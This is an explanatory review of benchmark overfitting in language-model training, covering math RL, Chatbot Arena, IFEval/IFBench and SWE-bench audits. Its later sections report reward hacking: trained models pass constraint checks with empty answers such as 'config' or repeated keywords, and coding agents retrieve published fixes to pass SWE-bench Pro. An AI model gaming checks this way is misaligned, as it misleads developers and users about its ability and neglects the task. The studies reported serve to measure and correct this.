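The smaller model's gaps were between −0.77% and 1.07%. Gaps were similarly small with another training algorithm, with a Llama model and on three further reasoning benchmarks. On HeadQA, practice on look-alike questions raised the larger model's accuracy by 23 points, and access to the test questions added another 0.4. At least for small models and this kind of training, keeping the test questions out of the training data reduces benchmark accuracy very little.

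A gap near zero is harder to interpret as evidence about the model's skill. The model may have generalized so well from the training split that seeing the test added nothing, or the two splits may be so alike that practicing on one is practically the same as practicing on the other. Chen and colleagues favor the second explanation and argue that doing well on unseen questions is no longer enough to demonstrate generalization.

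The oracle may also have been bad at exploiting the leak. Reinforcement learning never shows the model a correct solution, so the model learns nothing from problems it always fails. After training on the MATH test questions, the larger model still got 26% of them wrong, and a model that had learned the answers would probably have made fewer errors. Alternatively, Qwen's original training data could have contained both splits. Chen and colleagues discount this because training improved on the original model, but a model that had partly memorized the test could also improve.

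They also ran the comparison with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. The larger model's gap was about 35% on MATH and 5% on GSM8K, which they take as a sign that the measure can detect a gap when one exists. The contrast is weaker than it looks because fine-tuning made the model worse at mathematics. Even the copy trained on the MATH test answers scored 64.20%, below the 68.80% the model scored before any training.

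### Moving the test further away

In their most relevant experiment on whether the learned skills were broad or narrow, Chen and colleagues grouped 44,785 benchmark problems by meaning in an embedding space. They trained models on 2,000 problems from the center of one cluster, then tested them on five sets of problems at increasing distances from that center. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.25, 6.50, 5.00 and 1.25 points higher than its untrained version on the four nearest sets, in order of distance, and 2.50 points lower on the most distant set. The 3-billion-parameter model went from a gain of 2.25 points on the nearest set to a loss of 3.75 on the most distant.

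Comparing the same model before and after training rules out the explanation that the distant problems were just harder. The result supports the second premise of the charge, that skill declines with distance from the training tasks. The decline in both models is more convincing than the losses on the most distant problems, since each set had only 80 problems and a loss of 2.5 points is two problems. The training was also much narrower than anything a lab would do, and Amodei's argument is that variety prevents this decline.

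Another experiment gave the models problems with a false rule. One problem put addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 would equal 20, but the model still used the usual order. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.80% on ordinary problems to 41.20% on the altered ones, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.20% to 36.00%. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and found nearly all of them clear and solvable, so bad questions explain little of the drop.

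Chen and colleagues call this "definitive evidence" that the model recites instead of reasoning, but that goes too far because the model still solved two in five problems. The main comparison also includes only trained models, so they might have learned to ignore strange rules in pre-training, and practice on MATH might not have made this worse.

In another experiment, five copies of a model each trained on a different difficulty level of MATH. Their average scores across all levels ranged only from 78.60% to 80.10%. But the copy trained on the hardest problems beat the others' average on those problems by 9.12 points, while the copy trained on the easiest problems led by 2.62 points on its own level. Memorization may explain part of the lead, since each copy's score on its own level came from the problems it had trained on. Still, a single average can hide a weakness on hard problems, where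 users are likely to notice it.

### Chat rankings

On Chatbot Arena, a public website run by LMArena, users type any request, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models by a strength π, where model i beats model j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). A model twice as strong as another should therefore win two votes in three. Because users keep writing new requests, the arena is in effect a parallel test, and memorizing old questions should be of limited use.

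Developers can still practice for Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers who connect their models to the arena directly can keep every request those models receive, and estimates that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data. Some of this data amounts to leaked test questions, since 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Mostly, though, developers can use it to learn what arena users ask for and which answers they like.

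Singh and colleagues measured the value of such data by fine-tuning three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Training length was the same for each, but arena data made up 0, 30 or 70% of the training data. The rest was a mixture of instruction following, mathematics, code and tasks in many languages. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the arena, with GPT-4o as the judge and a Llama model of similar size as the opponent. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects.

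| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains from arena data are highly specific to the arena. Of the evidence so far, this comes closest to the experiment needed to test the charge, in which the same model gets the same amount of training each time and only the training data's resemblance to the test varies.

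Using MMLU as the second test weakens the conclusion. Examples of good chat answers are unlikely to teach a model law or chemistry, so the model could have become better at helping people even though its exam score stayed flat. A second test closer to the training examples, such as requests from a company's own customers, would be more informative. The fall in MMLU scores is also small and irregular, with the 30% version scoring below the 70% version, and each version was trained only once.

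By contrast, an earlier study found that exam results improved along with chat results. *Arena Learning* (2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model over several rounds on data from simulated arena battles. Its win rate on another chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, rose from 8.2% to 34.2%, and its average on a set of exam-style benchmarks that includes MMLU rose from 57.75 to 68.08. But the comparison is with the model before those rounds, so the improvement may come from more training of any kind. Singh and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed, so their study is the better test of what arena data adds.

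Most of the study is about other advantages. The arena let a few large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with a random error of typically 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. The same selection effect could explain some of the GSM1k results, and it requires no training on the test. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, a competitor whose models had appeared in the arena less often than those of the largest developers. They disclose this and say the experience prompted the study.

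### Llama 4 on the arena

In April 2025, Meta announced its open model Llama 4 Maverick with an arena score of 1417, which the blogger Zvi quotes from the announcement. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the score came from an unreleased "experimental chat version". People who tried the public model did not get the lively, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen.

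LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the battles, in which the experimental version consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). The public version entered the ranking a few days later, in 32nd place. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labeled its entry as experimental and that the arena's rules didn't forbid customized models. LMArena nevertheless said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

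The thirty-place gap between the two versions shows roughly how much tuning for voters can raise a model's rank without any leaked questions. The estimate is rough because Meta may have changed other things as well, and because the experimental version may have been one of the lucky ones among the 27. Meta also didn't publish a full set of other results for that version, so outsiders can't tell whether the tuning made it worse at anything else.

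LMArena responded by promising new rules to make its evaluations fair and reproducible. Later the same month, Singh and colleagues asked it to go further by permanently publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Such rules would remove the advantage of picking whichever version scored highest by luck, and would stop a company from advertising one model with another's score. They wouldn't stop a company from tuning the model it releases to please arena voters. That model would keep its high rank with new voters and new questions, and any weakness elsewhere would only appear on a different kind of test.

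## Instruction following: from IFEval to IFBench

IFEval, the standard benchmark for following instructions exactly, grades answers with short public programs, which labs have copied into their training. IFBench uses the same kind of grader but tests different requirements. Researchers have also published training data, so a team can train an open model on one set of requirements and test it on another.

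### IFEval's 25 templates

People often attach conditions to a request, such as a length limit. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether models meet such conditions. The test avoids human graders, who are slow and expensive, and grading by a second language model, which may be biased. It leaves out conditions like "write with a funny tone", on which readers can disagree, and uses 25 types that a short program can check. Some set the number of words, paragraphs or bullet points. Others require certain keywords, forbid commas or demand an answer in lower case.

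Each type is a template with blanks for details such as the number of words. IFEval has 541 prompts, each an ordinary request with one or more filled-in templates, known as constraints. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, wants the name, location and year, and adds "Use less than 487 words." The check amounts to one line of code:

`len(response.split()) < 487`

The check splits the answer into words, counts them and compares the total with the 487-word limit. Zhou and colleagues' sample answer (John Gamgee, London, 1876) passes. "I don't know" would pass too, because the check doesn't test what the answer says about ice rinks.

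The usual IFEval score is the percentage of prompts on which the answer meets every constraint. GPT-4 scored 76.89% when the benchmark came out in November 2023. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion weights scored above 80%.

### How labs turned the test into training data

Turning IFEval into training data takes little work, since anyone can attach its templates to new requests. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes adding randomly chosen IFEval templates to synthetic requests, such as one for an essay about machine learning. Several models answered, and a Python program checked the answers. NVIDIA then trained Nemotron-4 to prefer those that passed over those that failed.

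In one round of this preference training, Nemotron-4's IFEval score rose from 61.7 to 78.2. Its score on MMLU, the academic exam, rose by 0.1, and its scores on grade-school mathematics and basic programming rose by 2.6 and 3.6. One would expect practice with IFEval's templates to produce such a jump on IFEval, but the training data also included many other kinds of request, and NVIDIA reports no run without the IFEval-style ones.

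The practice has since grown. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a later NVIDIA recipe that began with 56,000 synthetic prompts built from IFEval's taxonomy, each with one to ten constraints. NVIDIA filtered these down to 40,000, then made 60,000 more by attaching IFEval's constraints to requests from real chatbot users, so all of these prompts are evaluation-shaped tasks.

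### New constraints

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, a set of 300 prompts built from 58 constraints that IFEval doesn't contain. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, collected some of the constraints from people who had tried them on chatbots and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. One requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, another requires two statements for every question, and a third requires words whose lengths are all prime numbers. The team attached the constraints to real user requests that it had kept unpublished, and people checked that each constraint made sense with its request.

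Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench, although many models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's small set of constraints.

The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because the team deliberately included difficult constraints. GPT-4 also scored almost 77% on IFEval in the month the benchmark was released, when OpenAI had little or no chance to train on it, so a high score didn't require training for the benchmark. The scores of tiny models are more suspicious, since a model with 2 billion weights would not normally follow instructions better than GPT-4.

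### Training on a wider set

The training experiments are better evidence. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraints for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. Their method, IF-RLVR, attaches one or more constraints to each request and uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for each one it meets.

They applied it to an intermediate version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The released version, which was trained further with its own automatic checks, is a useful comparison.

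| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate Tulu 3 8B | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Released Tulu 3 8B | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| Intermediate version after IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

(The paper's introduction gives the final IFBench score as 45.9.)

The model gained 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench. If training on such constraints taught the model only those constraints, its IFBench score should have barely changed.

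Some of the gain probably comes from training constraints that resemble the test constraints. Both IFTrain and IFBench include a constraint that requires a given keyword at a set position in a set sentence. IFTrain also requires a palindrome where IFBench requires ten, and copying a span of characters where IFBench requires copying a span of words. But IFBench's format constraints, such as nested brackets and title case, have few close matches in IFTrain, and the score on those still rose from 35.2 to 64.3. The model therefore learned at least something more general than the training constraints.

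In a series of smaller experiments, Pyatkin and colleagues changed one feature of the training data at a time:

- **Number of IFEval templates.** They trained on all 29 IFTrain constraints plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. The full 25 gave the best IFEval score but made less difference on IFBench. So practice on the benchmark's own templates helped mainly on that benchmark.
- **Constraints per request.** IFEval attaches at most three constraints to a request and IFBench at most two. Training with up to five or six still produced better scores than training with up to three.
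- **Range of numbers.** A model that practiced with limits of 20 to 40 sentences, then faced limits of 1 to 20 in the test, did consistently worse than one that had practiced with the test's range. A range that included the test's but extended beyond it worked as well, and often better.
- **Missing categories.** Leaving out all length constraints or all keyword constraints hurt the IFEval score most. Leaving out upper and lower case, or format, barely mattered, perhaps because the model could already do those or could learn them from the rest.

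The result on number ranges is an example of narrow learning, because some of the skill depended on the numbers the model had practiced with, even when the wording of the constraint stayed the same. In the terms of the first section, skill declined with distance from the training distribution D, and a wider D reduced the problem.

The conversation format used in training also affected scores. IFBench has a second version in which the user first gets an answer, then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on such conversations, and it scored 34.7 on the ordinary, single-request version. It scored 45.9 when trained on single requests and 54.8 when trained on a mixture, so the mixture worked better than training only on the test's own format.

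Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found similar transfer when they trained three models first on IFEval's constraints and then on IFTrain's. IFEval scores rose by 25 to 40 points and IFBench scores by 15 to 18. The difference is misleading, because an earlier stage of training to please users had lowered the IFEval scores by 12 to 21 points. Measured from before that stage, the gains were 13 to 20 points on IFEval and 17 to 19 on IFBench.

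### Passing the check without answering

The AlpacaEval scores in the table are more worrying. AlpacaEval uses one language model to judge the quality of another's answers to general requests, and Tulu's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after IF-RLVR. Its mathematics and exam scores fell by only one or two points, so the model had kept most of what it knew but gave worse answers.

Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example. The model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, in an answer with at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" five times and four other keywords, including "shoulder". Its answer repeats the keywords in bold over and over, with no mathematics. The programs count words, keywords and highlights, so the model could earn the reward without working out a price.

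This is reward hacking, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo et al., October 2026) shows that it isn't limited to Tulu. The researchers trained Tulu and two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on the 95,373 prompts that the IFBench team had released. They trained each Qwen3 model both with and without a written reasoning stage, which makes five settings in all. They measured constraint satisfaction with IFBench's own programs. To measure response quality, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ignore the constraint and rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer served the request.

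On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five settings.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a constraint such as using only words of prime length makes a subject like relativity harder to explain well. But this doesn't account for the whole loss. Quality fell most, by 2.05 points, on prompts where the new model met a constraint that the old model had missed, but it also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the old model had already met the constraint.

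One of these prompts asks for an explanation of a Python function and forbids using any word more than five times. Before training, a Qwen3 model gave a sensible three-sentence explanation that passed the check, so the constraint didn't rule out a good answer. After training, its whole answer was "config", which also passes. Shorter answers are less likely to break the rule.

Yoon and colleagues also tested the trained models on three benchmarks whose written criteria cover content and style as well as form. IF-RLVR improved on the models before training in only 14 of 45 comparisons (nine measures in each of five settings). On ComplexBench, one of the three benchmarks, Tulu's score for format rose from 51.43 to 55.35, while its score for useful and factual content fell from 58.89 to 49.99. This is close to what the charge of narrow skills predicts, which is that models improve on what the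 grader checks and get worse at other parts of the same job.

Larger models give similar answers. Yoon and colleagues sent DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, a request with no added constraint. It gave a full explanation, which a panel of three AI judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the researchers added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This reply passes on IFBench, but the judges rated it 2.00. Among the frontier models in the study, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers.

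That comparison doesn't reveal the cause, because the models differ in many ways and their makers don't publish all their training data. OLMo 3, an open model family, allows a closer comparison because its developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues examined, the later version met more constraints and gave worse answers. But the later versions were also trained on other tasks, so the five controlled settings remain the best evidence that the checks are responsible.

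The problem also affects how people read the scores. Artificial Analysis, whose model rankings are widely used, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint scores. A model can therefore score high without answering the question, even though IFBench exposed overfitting to IFEval.

### Rewarding the answer as well as the constraint

One remedy is to reward good answers too, so Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. An answer that met a constraint earned an extra point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point if not. Tulu's AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but its IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 for training on the checks alone. Most of the transfer to new constraints was lost, though Pyatkin and colleagues call the loss slight. The run may have been shorter than the main one, so it may understate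 what a combined reward can achieve.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had more success. They point out that a badly written summary can earn the full reward for staying under 300 words. For models that always reason before answering, they gave no reward to answers that broke a constraint. An answer that met every constraint earned 1 point plus a bonus between 0 and 1, based on how a reward model rated it against other answers to the same prompt. For a model that can also answer without reasoning first, they ran the constraint training only on answers given without reasoning, because they thought this was less likely to produce poor answers. Scores on ArenaHard, the chat benchmark, still fell, but only by 2 to 4 points.

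Yoon and colleagues wanted to avoid running a second model during training. Their method, CALIF, starts from Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the answer:

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The first term on the right is high when the answer meets the constraints. The second is high when the answer is a likely reply to the request without the constraints. The third doesn't depend on the answer, so training can ignore it. IF-RLVR rewards the first term and leaves out the second. "Config" scores perfectly on the first term but badly on the second, because a one-word reply is a very unlikely explanation of a function.

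Yoon and colleagues measure the second term using a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. They compute how probable the answer is under this copy, given only the request, by averaging the log-probability over the answer's tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). An average closer to zero means a more expected answer.

Simply adding this value to the reward fails because repeated phrases are the easiest text to predict. When Yoon and colleagues tried it on the smaller Qwen3 model, average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

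CALIF therefore rewards a range of values. Before training begins, the old model answers each request twice, with the constraints and without them. Yoon and colleagues compute the average log-probability of both answers given the request alone, and call the results ℓ₀ and ℓ₁. Usually ℓ₀ is lower, because constraints push an answer away from the most natural reply. During training, a new answer with value ℓ earns:

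- the share of constraints it meets, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- the same share plus a bonus of 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the answer meets at least one constraint
- nothing, if ℓ is above ℓ₁.

"Config" would fall below ℓ₀, so it would still earn the basic reward but no bonus. A phrase repeated for a thousand tokens would rise above ℓ₁ and earn nothing.

With CALIF, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 34.64, and quality went from 4.51 to 4.59. CALIF also improved 40 of the 45 scores on the three broader benchmarks. IF-RLVR beat CALIF on only four of the 45, all for format, the category closest to the training constraints.

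CALIF keeps less than half of IF-RLVR's gain in constraint satisfaction. Much of the rest of that gain probably came from answers that neglected the request. When Yoon and colleagues removed the lower limit ℓ₀ for the smaller Qwen3 model, so that unlikely answers could earn the bonus too, constraint satisfaction rose from 28.78 to 43.00 but quality fell from 4.01 to 2.16. If such answers do account for much of IF-RLVR's gain, an IFBench score of 45 from training on the checks alone exaggerates how much better the model has become at following instructions.

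The quality ratings come from a language model, which could score longer answers higher because of their length. But "config" and the repeated keywords are clearly failures, and the model also gave lower scores to the long, repetitive text.

### Checking style and content

A study from Tsinghua University is more favorable to this kind of training. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge whether an answer met constraints on style and content. Each of the two checks determined half the reward. The 22,000 training instructions averaged 6.2 constraints each, and about three-quarters of the constraints were on style or content.

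The team trained an earlier version of Tulu 3 8B, which had learned only by imitating written answers. Its IFEval score rose from 68.4 to 84.5, with gains on most types of constraint, including types that weren't in the training data. All the training instructions were single requests in English, but the model also improved on long conversations in several languages. Its score on a test of following a developer's standing instructions rose from 33.2 to 54.7.

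Quality didn't collapse either. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, perhaps partly because the model was poor at chat to begin with. The study's second model, a reasoning model, fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. Neither result resembles the drop in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment.

Peng and colleagues also trained a model with the code checks alone. Its score on CFBench, which tests a wide range of constraint types, fell from 63.0 before training to 59.0, while the full method raised it to 72.0. The comparison is a little unfair to code checks, because without the judge the model got no reward for most of the constraints in its training data. Still, the result fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that training with code checks alone can make a model worse at instructions the checks don't cover.

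The way Peng and colleagues wrote their constraints may also have helped. They took answers from high-quality datasets and asked a language model to list constraints that each answer already met. A content constraint written this way probably describes something a good answer would contain, so a model can't satisfy it with a string of keywords.

### What variety can and can't fix

Models trained on more kinds of constraint, wider ranges of numbers and more than one form of conversation did better on constraints that weren't in their training. This supports Amodei's case for varied environments, at least within instruction following, but it doesn't show whether the gains extend to other subjects, such as mathematics or coding.

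Training on a wider variety of constraints didn't fix the narrowness of the grader. Pyatkin and colleagues trained on up to 54 constraints, but all their checks had the same gap: a model could pass without answering the request. Adding a 55th constraint with the same kind of check would give the model more practice at satisfying constraints but still wouldn't reward it for answering. In the formula for the training objective, J(θ), variety changes the tasks x, while the loss of quality comes from the reward r. The methods that preserved quality all changed something other than variety: CALIF, VerIF and the reward models added a term for the answer itself, and NVIDIA also restricted its training to a mode where poor answers were less likely.

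## Coding: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench's grader is stricter than IFBench's, because the model's code has to run and pass a project's tests. Builders of training tasks have also copied SWE-bench's format openly and often.

### How an item works

Each SWE-bench item works like the date-counting bug described earlier, and the model never sees the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) distinguishes fail-to-pass tests, which fail until the issue is fixed, from pass-to-pass tests, which must keep passing.

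The project's developers wrote the fail-to-pass tests to confirm their own fix, so the tests can reject another fix that works just as well. Many items in the original SWE-bench of 2023 had this problem. In 2024 OpenAI therefore asked software engineers to review 1,699 of its items, with three people on each, and kept 500. Scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

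### Training in the same format

SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench and SWE-smith use this format for training. SWE-smith has about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, according to *Confucius Code Agent* (2025).

Training on such tasks has helped on other coding tests. In *daVinci-Env* (2026), a model with 32 billion weights scored over 29 points higher on HumanEval, an older test of writing short Python functions, after training on OpenSWE, another open set of this kind. Scores also rose on three mathematics tests and, by about 5 to 8 points, on two science tests, but barely changed on MMLU, the academic exam. The comparison is with the same models before training, so some other kind of training might have helped as much. The gain was smaller in *Terminal-Universe* (2026), where training on about 10,300 worked examples from software repositories raised a model's average on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line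 work, from 47.0% to 50.0%.

The most detailed study of transfer comes from Surge AI, which sells training tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights, by reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks. Experts had written 1,000 of these in SWE-bench's format and 700 in the style of Terminal-Bench. The reward for a repository task was:

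R = (share of fail-to-pass tests passed) × (1 if all pass-to-pass tests passed, otherwise 0)

An attempt that passed 3 of 12 new tests earned 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke an existing feature earned nothing. Partial credit matters most on hard tasks. If a model solves a task one time in ten, there is a 43% chance that all eight of its attempts will fail, and with pass/fail grading it would learn nothing from them.

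| Benchmark | Main difference from the training tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Same format | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Larger features | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same format, unfamiliar agent software | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Builds that take hours, unfamiliar agent software | 5.0% | 25.0% |

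Scores improved least on SWE-bench Pro, where they should have improved most if practice in SWE-bench's format mainly taught the quirks of that format. The gain of 35 solved tasks there was not statistically significant on its own. The combined gain across benchmarks was significant, even when Mehta and colleagues counted only benchmarks released after Surge had collected its tasks.

Their reading of individual attempts suggests that the model had learned to carry every requirement through to the end, which is a useful habit in most programming work. One DeepSWE task listed 20 requirements, including two functions that had to belong to a particular object. Before training, the model built nearly the whole feature but put those two functions elsewhere, and it failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it passed all 137.

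The study has some weaknesses besides Surge's commercial interest. Mehta and colleagues ran the trained model on each benchmark only once, and on SWE-Marathon it went from solving one task to solving five out of 20. They also didn't train a second copy on other kinds of task, so the gains may not depend on the format. They mention earlier work in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's SWE-bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

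*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) comes closer to that missing comparison. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on other coding tasks scored 32.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-Play-32B, which was trained on tasks like the benchmark's, scored 31.2%. The models differed in more than the type of training task, but the result suggests that training on similar tasks gives no great advantage even on the benchmark itself.

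These experiments are evidence against the charge's second premise, that skill drops quickly as tasks become less like the training tasks, but only for a certain kind of work. In nearly all these tests, as in the training tasks, the model gets a written request and a program checks the result.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six software engineers examine each of the 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. On 23 February it reported that at least 59.4% of these items had material flaws.

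In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required details of the original fix. In one item, from the code-checking tool pylint, the task is to make diagrams show Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a working solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the description left out. An item from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

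The flaws affect about 82 items (59.4% of 138), or 16.4% of the full 500. If passing those 82 requires knowing the original fix, a model that doesn't know it can solve at most 418 items, a score of 83.6%.

This ceiling is approximate. OpenAI called the flawed items "extremely difficult or impossible", but a model might solve some by guessing a name like `get_annotation` from the project's naming conventions. The audit also skipped the 362 items that o3 usually solved, some of which may accept incomplete fixes. Still, the leading score of 80.9% was already within three points of the ceiling, so further gains would have been little evidence of skill. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10% faulty items and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

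OpenAI also found signs of contamination, in the narrow sense of leaked items. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. If all 31 successes came from such knowledge, they added 6.2 points to the score.

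To see whether other labs' models had the same problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each item for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code of one fix from a short hint. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from a second fix, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct line numbers for a third. Because GPT-5 had access to the original fixes, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI published examples but no rates, so it's unclear how much leaks raised each model's score.

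### Familiar projects

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much familiarity with a project helps models. They disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified while leaving the bugs and tests intact. Their software reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code near the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`.

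Four models scored 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points lower on disguised versions of the tasks than on the originals. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and new names lowered scores more than any other single change. The models also spent many more steps exploring, since they could no longer go straight to the relevant code.

Unfamiliar names might make tasks harder even for a model that had never seen the project. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.27% on both the original and disguised versions. But it solved only about 19 of the 110 tasks, so a loss proportional to the earlier one would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

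Familiarity with a project is different from knowledge of a particular fix. Learning where Django keeps its database code helps a model with real work on Django. It doesn't help with a company's private code, so the original score overstates the performance such a company should expect.

### SWE-bench Pro

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript, and many fixes span several files. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on these tasks in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in that post, which was published on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

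An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of them broken, while panels of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Some tests were too strict, others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, and some task descriptions were misleading or left out requirements.

A score of 80.3% means the model solved 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' figure of 249 broken tasks, it passed at least 105. Weak tests can explain many of these passes, since they were the main fault in about 30 tasks in the first review and 69 in the second. That leaves at least 26 passes by the first count and 36 by the second on tasks where a correct solution could easily fail. A model could have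 passed those by guessing well, remembering the fix or finding it during the test.

### Looking up the answer

An agent with access to the web or to a project's later history can sometimes copy the published fix for a SWE-bench task.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for the coding company Cursor, compared scores on SWE-bench Pro with and without such access. When Cursor closed off these sources, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Cursor's Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

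An AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Those attempts made up about 55 points of its score, but the score fell only 14 points without access to the fixes, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks on its own. Counting retrieved fixes therefore overstates how much they inflate a score.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a model at the AI company Poolside whose SWE-bench Pro score rose by about 20% over a weekend of reinforcement learning, to about 64%, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. The model had been finding the known fixes and was rewarded for copying them. Critics of training modeled on benchmarks predict a large gain on one test and none elsewhere, but here the cause was a flaw in the environment, not the resemblance between training and test. The ranking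 company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Accounting for the rise

Retrieval probably explains only a minority of the 57-point rise on SWE-bench Pro. Without access to the answers, Opus 4.8 still scored 73.0%, about 50 points above the early figure of 23.3%. That difference is approximate because Cursor's setup may have differed from the one behind the early figure.

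The effect of leaked items is harder to estimate. In February OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of leakage on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Later models have had more chance to train on the public repositories. Some labs correct for leakage themselves. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe removing problems that showed signs of memorization before reporting its main SWE-bench figures.

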